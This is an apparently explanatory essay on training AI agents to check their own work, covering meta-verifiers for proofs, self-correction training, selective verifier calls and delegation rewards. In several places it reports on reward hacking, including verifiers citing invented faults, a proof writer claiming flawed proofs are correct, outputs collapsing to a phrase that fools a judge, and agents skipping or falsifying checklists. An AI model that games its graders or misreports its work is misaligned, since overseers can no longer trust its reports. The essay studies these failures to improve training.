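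More surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to verify solved 38.4% of the test problems, against 38.9% for the version trained to solve them, and it used about 1,150 tokens per answer compared with nearly 4,500. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the model checking only when it recognises that its reasoning has probably gone wrong. If so, it learned when to check as a by-product of learning to verify, but they didn't measure when the checks happened. In their closest test, they used GPT-4.1 to plant mistakes in half-finished reasoning, and the model trained to verify reached the right answer more often than the others. This shows that it recovers better from errors, but not that it checks at the right times. The difference in length may also have arisen because training to solve problems encouraged long answers.

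Alternating the two kinds of training, with the model judging answers it had just produced, gave the best solver. At the largest size, this solver reached 40.3%, compared with 37.2% when every training step mixed both goals.

### Checking the verifier's complaints

A verdict on a short answer is easy to score. A verifier that reviews a proof or a program also has to explain what is wrong, and a reward for the verdict alone doesn't measure that explanation. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary prose.

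DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof, generated candidate proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the faults it found in a proof and grade it on the same scale. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

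A verifier could earn this reward in full by correctly grading a bad proof 0, even if it invented the faults it cited. In an agent loop, such a verifier would flag every piece of wrong work but send the main agent to fix faults that don't exist.

The remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's reports to provide the meta-verifier's training data. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported by invented faults earned little reward. On proofs set aside for testing, the reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier graded the proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the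 true improvement may be smaller.

Confirming a complaint is easier than finding a fault, so the team used this to replace the mathematicians' grading. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent reports and the meta-verifier votes on the complaints. The proof gets the lowest grade given if enough confirmed reports support that grade. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof counts as correct. This procedure supplied all the grades in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the grades agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Like any repeated check by the same model, it can still miss the same fault every time. The faulty proof then enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

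### Learning to admit a fault and repair it

Shao and colleagues also found that the model writing the proofs was a poor judge of them. When they prompted it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair those flaws once it had the verifier's report. They therefore trained it to produce an honest assessment along with each proof, using the reward

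R = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-analysis

A complete proof that the model grades correctly scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model presents it as complete and 0.24 if the model honestly describes its faults. Fixing the faults before submitting adds another 0.76, more than three times what the model gains by admitting them.

The trained model then revised its proofs until it gave them full marks or reached a limit of eight attempts. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average grade from the project's own verifier rose as the limit increased. Human experts graded a larger run, in which the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. That run started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof, and allowed up to 16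 rounds of revision, so much of its success came from the amount of computation. Huang and Yang's prompted loop also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, using general-purpose models.

Earlier work shows why training a model on examples of corrected mistakes can fail. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. The mistakes in the examples didn't match the ones the trained model made, so it learned to correct errors other than its own. It also learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it almost unchanged.

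SCoRe replaced imitation with two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded the second answer and penalised the model if its first answer strayed from what the original model would have written, so the model could gain only by making better revisions. The second stage rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer right and a penalty for turning a right one wrong. On competition maths, the model's second answers became better on average than its first, whereas before training its revisions had made its answers worse. SCoRe is now mostly of historical interest because it predates models that check their work as they reason, and it always used exactly two attempts with no verifier's findings in between.

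Neither method teaches an agent when to check. DeepSeek's model has to write an assessment after every proof, and SCoRe's model has to answer every problem twice.

### Paying for checks only where they help

*LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to train a model to choose when to check. It trains a four-billion-parameter model to decide whether two photographs show the same object, such as the same pair of earphones from two angles. The model can answer at once, or mark a suspicious region in each photograph and send the regions to a verifier. The verifier consists of two image-matching programs that return similarity scores, one for surface appearance and one for shape.

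Before training, the researchers ran the original model on each training example twice, once without the verifier and once with its results. If the model was right without help, they labelled the example "not needed". If it was right only with the verifier's results, they labelled it "needed". They then relabelled some of each kind "uncertain", so that the model wouldn't learn too rigid a boundary. The main reward is for a correct answer, and a smaller reward depends on the label:

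| Label | Model calls the verifier | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Reward | Penalty |
| Not needed | Small penalty | Small reward |
| Uncertain | Intermediate reward | Nothing |

A model could still collect these smaller rewards while getting the answer wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore capped them on wrong answers, so that they could add at most 0.06 to the total reward or subtract at most 0.12. Loosening the caps to 0.10 and 0.20 lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 77.1%, which shows how sensitive such training is to the details of the reward.

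| Version | Accuracy | Share of cases checked |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no verifier | 73.3% | 0% |
| Trained on the same data, no verifier | 75.8% | 0% |
| Trained with the verifier, without the labels | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| Full method | 80.7% | 12.1% |

The full method scored 4.9 points higher than the version that never checks. With the labels, the model also checked less than half as often without losing accuracy. Always calling the verifier took 610 milliseconds per case, against 337 for the selective policy and 258 for answering directly. Guo and colleagues don't report the accuracy of constant checking, so the selective policy may have saved time by giving up some accuracy.

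The policy was also less selective than the overall figures suggest. The trained model called the verifier on 11% of the two-picture comparisons the original model had got wrong and 7% of those it had got right. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 23% and 14%. Because the original model had got far more cases right than wrong, about three in five calls went to cases it could already answer, compared with nearly three in four if the calls had been random. Even if every call on a previously wrong case had corrected it, those calls would explain at most about 4.7 of the 7.4 points gained over the original model. The rest must have come from other effects of the training.

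On TWIN-Eval, the test set most like the training data, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 74.5%. It also fell, to 76.5%, in the version trained without a verifier, so most of the loss came from the training rather than from calling the verifier. The training had concentrated on hard cases: near-identical products and objects photographed in very different conditions. In a sample of 1,000 test cases, the model's accuracy rose nearly nine points on cases of that kind and fell almost 20 points on the others. Training a policy on hard cases can evidently make it less accurate on easy ones.

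### Learning to notice a dead end

In a photograph comparison, the model makes only one decision about checking, and the reward follows almost immediately. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a 35-billion-parameter model, addresses the harder case of an agent that searches the web for dozens of turns.

Two models produced the training examples. One researched a question, while the other, the supervisor, monitored the run for points when a review seemed worthwhile: repeated searches, a long stretch without progress, or an important conclusion that needed confirmation. Each time, the supervisor separated established facts from guesses, using only the evidence found so far, and proposed a next step before the first model continued. The team then removed the supervisor's messages and put the reviews into the first model's reasoning. A model trained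 on these runs learns to pause and review its progress without a supervisor.

The team tested the result on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. A fixed line in the model's standing instructions turns the behaviour on.

| Version | Accuracy | Output tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.0% | 14,851 | 65.2 |
| Trained model, checking off | 81.0% | 23,245 | 84.8 |
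| Trained model, checking on | 85.5% | 21,962 | 82.1 |

With checking on, the model scored 4.5 points higher and wrote about 5% less, because it abandoned fruitless searches sooner. In one printed example, about an actor's first wife, the model reviewed its evidence at turn 20, determined that its candidate matched only some of the clues, and found the right name at turn 30. A baseline model kept searching broadly, settled on Tom Selleck although he didn't fit all the clues, and gave a wrong answer after 48 turns.

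These are self-checks within the agent's own context, so they lack the independence of a separate verifier. *Sage-A1.5* also compares having the behaviour only with not having it. It doesn't test a harness that asks for the same kind of review every 20 turns, which might have worked as well. The figures come from a specialised teacher model, one of several whose skills the laboratory merged into the final model. The report gives no separate result for checking in the final model, and acknowledges that merging loses some of the teachers' best performance.

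Guo and colleagues labelled each case by whether the verifier changed the result, while the agent in *Sage-A1.5* learned from a supervisor model's opinion about when a review was due, with no matching unreviewed run for comparison. If the supervisor paused too often or overlooked a kind of error, the trained agent will tend to do the same.

### Training an agent to delegate

To call a verifier subagent, an agent also has to know how to hand work to another model run. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best-known example of training for this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the main agent as

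r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term scores the outcome of the task. The second rewards a real gain in speed over doing the work in sequence, which discourages an agent from doing everything alone. The third rewards subagents that finish their jobs, which discourages starting pointless ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall gradually to zero during training. The extra terms get the agent to try delegation early on, and by the end it gets no reward for starting subagents the task doesn't need. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the method or measure what each term contributes.

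A model that delegates readily may still delegate poorly. *SwarmBench* (2026) prompted several models to coordinate subagents, then measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents.

The Shanghai laboratory also trained delegation, first through imitation and then through feedback from a teacher model. Its subagents return their results with supporting evidence, any open questions and an assessment of their own work. Turning delegation on raised the final model's BrowseComp score from 81.7% to 82.8%, and its score for writing research reports from 43.7 to 47.5. In a survey of 50 YouTube channels, the main agent gave a subagent the wrong owner for one channel. The subagent checked the claim and corrected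 it, and the main agent used the correction in its report. This was useful verification, but the subagent did it as part of a research assignment.

Neither method trains the main agent specifically to call a reviewer. A reward for speed would tend to discourage calling one, because a reviewer can't start until there is work to review and therefore adds to the total time.

### Why the timing is hard to teach

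In a long task, an agent may decide to check at step 40 but not receive its reward until step 400, and that reward also reflects everything else it did. At the rates used in earlier examples, one check raises the chance of success from 70% to 77.6%. Distinguishing that improvement from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 270 runs with the check and another 270 without it. Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both compare only eight attempts per task. Training averages over thousands of tasks, so a model can still learn that checks help in general, but to learn where they help, it needs enough evidence from each kind of situation.

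Many tasks provide no useful training signal because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the common training method scores each attempt against the others at the same task, so the model learns nothing when all of them pass or all of them fail. Rewarding parts of a task can shorten the wait for feedback, but only where partial results can be scored. For machine-learning experiments, *Sage-A1.5* divides a run at each new experimental result and scores each part separately.

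Length penalties, which developers use to stop models from writing too much, lower the reward for every check, while the benefit appears only in some runs. A penalty is reasonable in itself because it represents c/L, the cost of a check relative to the loss from a wrong result, but it usually stays the same while the stakes vary. Suppose a correct result earns 1 and the length penalty for a check reduces the reward by 0.02. With the example rates, an agent then does best by skipping the check whenever it is more than 87.5% likely to be right. If it is 90% likely to be right about a change to a payment system, and a mistake there would cost $10,000, it has learned to skip a check worth up to $120.

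An agent that reports an unresolved bug may also score no better than one that hides it, and may score worse if the grader relies on the closing message. DeepSeek's reward for honest assessments addresses this, but it requires a verifier that can accurately judge the work's quality. Training only on smooth, successful runs also gives the model few examples of an agent discovering its own mistake. *Sage-A1.5* deliberately kept some runs in its science training data in which a tool failed and the agent noticed, changed its approach and recovered.

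When another model supplies the reward, the agent can learn to score well with that judge without doing the task properly. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. They multiply the learning signal by s − f, where s is the judge's detection rate and f is its false alarm rate, so a judge with 60% detection and 10% false alarms gives half the signal of a perfect one. In one experiment they cite, the trainers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model's maths score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right.

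A judge's errors do far more damage when the model can trigger them on purpose. Some judges approve an answer because it opens with a phrase that sounds like reasoning. In a training run against such a judge, 94% of the outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A judge that rewarded visible checking would similarly encourage the agent to write that it has verified its work and move on. Models already do something similar without that reward. Chen and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that most apparent self-checks in a model's reasoning have little effect on its final answer.

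The right times to check change during training. LocalAgent's labels record what the original model needed, and some go out of date as the model improves. Fresh labels would require new paired runs, which take little compute for photographs but much more for a programming task that takes hours.

### Does the habit have to be trained?

The argument for training over prompting has four premises: which checks are worthwhile depends on the agent's chance of error; no fixed rule tracks that chance; models don't reliably follow rules about checking when given them in a prompt; and training can teach the judgement that the rules lack. If all four are true, even a well-written prompt or harness will miss useful checks and waste effort on unnecessary ones.

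According to the value formula, the value of a check depends on the agent's chance of error. LocalAgent's labels show this case by case, since they would be different for a stronger model. The value also depends on how much a mistake would harm the user, which an agent might not know even if it knew exactly how likely it was to be wrong. However good the training, someone has to supply that information in the request or the harness.

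A harness can use more than simple rules, such as checking after every edit, which don't follow the chance of error. It can adjust its thresholds from past verdicts, as OMVV does, or track how often an agent fails at each kind of task. Even the moments that the supervisor in *Sage-A1.5* looked for, such as repeated searches, are partly visible in a log. The agent does have access to doubts that never reach the log, and a trained policy could act on those. In the regular-expression task, however, there was apparently no doubt to act on, so better timing wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

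The evidence that models follow such rules unreliably is the strongest of the four, at least for the models tested. Greenblatt's agents skipped or falsified their checklists, and DeepSeek's proof writer approved flawed proofs when prompted to assess them. But a separate verifier found those flaws, so the proof writer's failure supports using a separate verifier as much as it supports training.

The weakest premise is that training can teach a model when to check. Training can evidently make a model check more, and is presumably why Claude Opus 5 does so unprompted, but the model makers' guides show that newer models still misjudge how much checking a task needs. LocalAgent learned to check hard cases somewhat more often than easy ones, but only on a narrow task and with poor results on one benchmark. The web-search agent improved with its learned reviews, but nobody compared its timing with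 a fixed schedule. A convincing test would compare learned, fixed and random timing on long tasks, with the same number of checks for each, and none of these experiments did so.

A more practical objection is that even if all four premises are true, knowing when to check is worth little, because a harness can impose a review on every task. In the trial of 17 designs, doing so added at most a quarter to the average cost of a run.

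In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, where a check costs $1, checking only the hard tasks gains $1.18 more per task than checking everything. Over half of that advantage comes from avoiding false alarms on easy tasks. If the agent reproduces each reported fault before changing anything, so that b falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the advantage shrinks to 30 cents. If the check also costs only 10 cents, checking everything gains 15 cents more per task than checking only the hard tasks, because the easy tasks still contain a few errors worth catching. These figures assume that the agent identifies every hard task correctly, which no trained model has come close to doing.

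The objection therefore holds when reviewing finished work takes little time or compute. In that case, a developer would do better to improve the verifier and make repairs safer than to train the agent's timing. The objection is much weaker when the useful check comes in the middle of a task. A harness can easily detect that an agent is trying to finish, but it can't as easily detect that turn 20 of a search is the right time to question a candidate. Reviewing every step would multiply the false alarms and soon take more effort than the work itself. The objection also doesn't help when each check takes a lot of time or money, such as a laboratory experiment, a day of computation or an hour with a specialist. A developer can't require such checks on every task, so someone or something has to choose when to use them, and even a modest improvement in the agent's judgement could justify the training.
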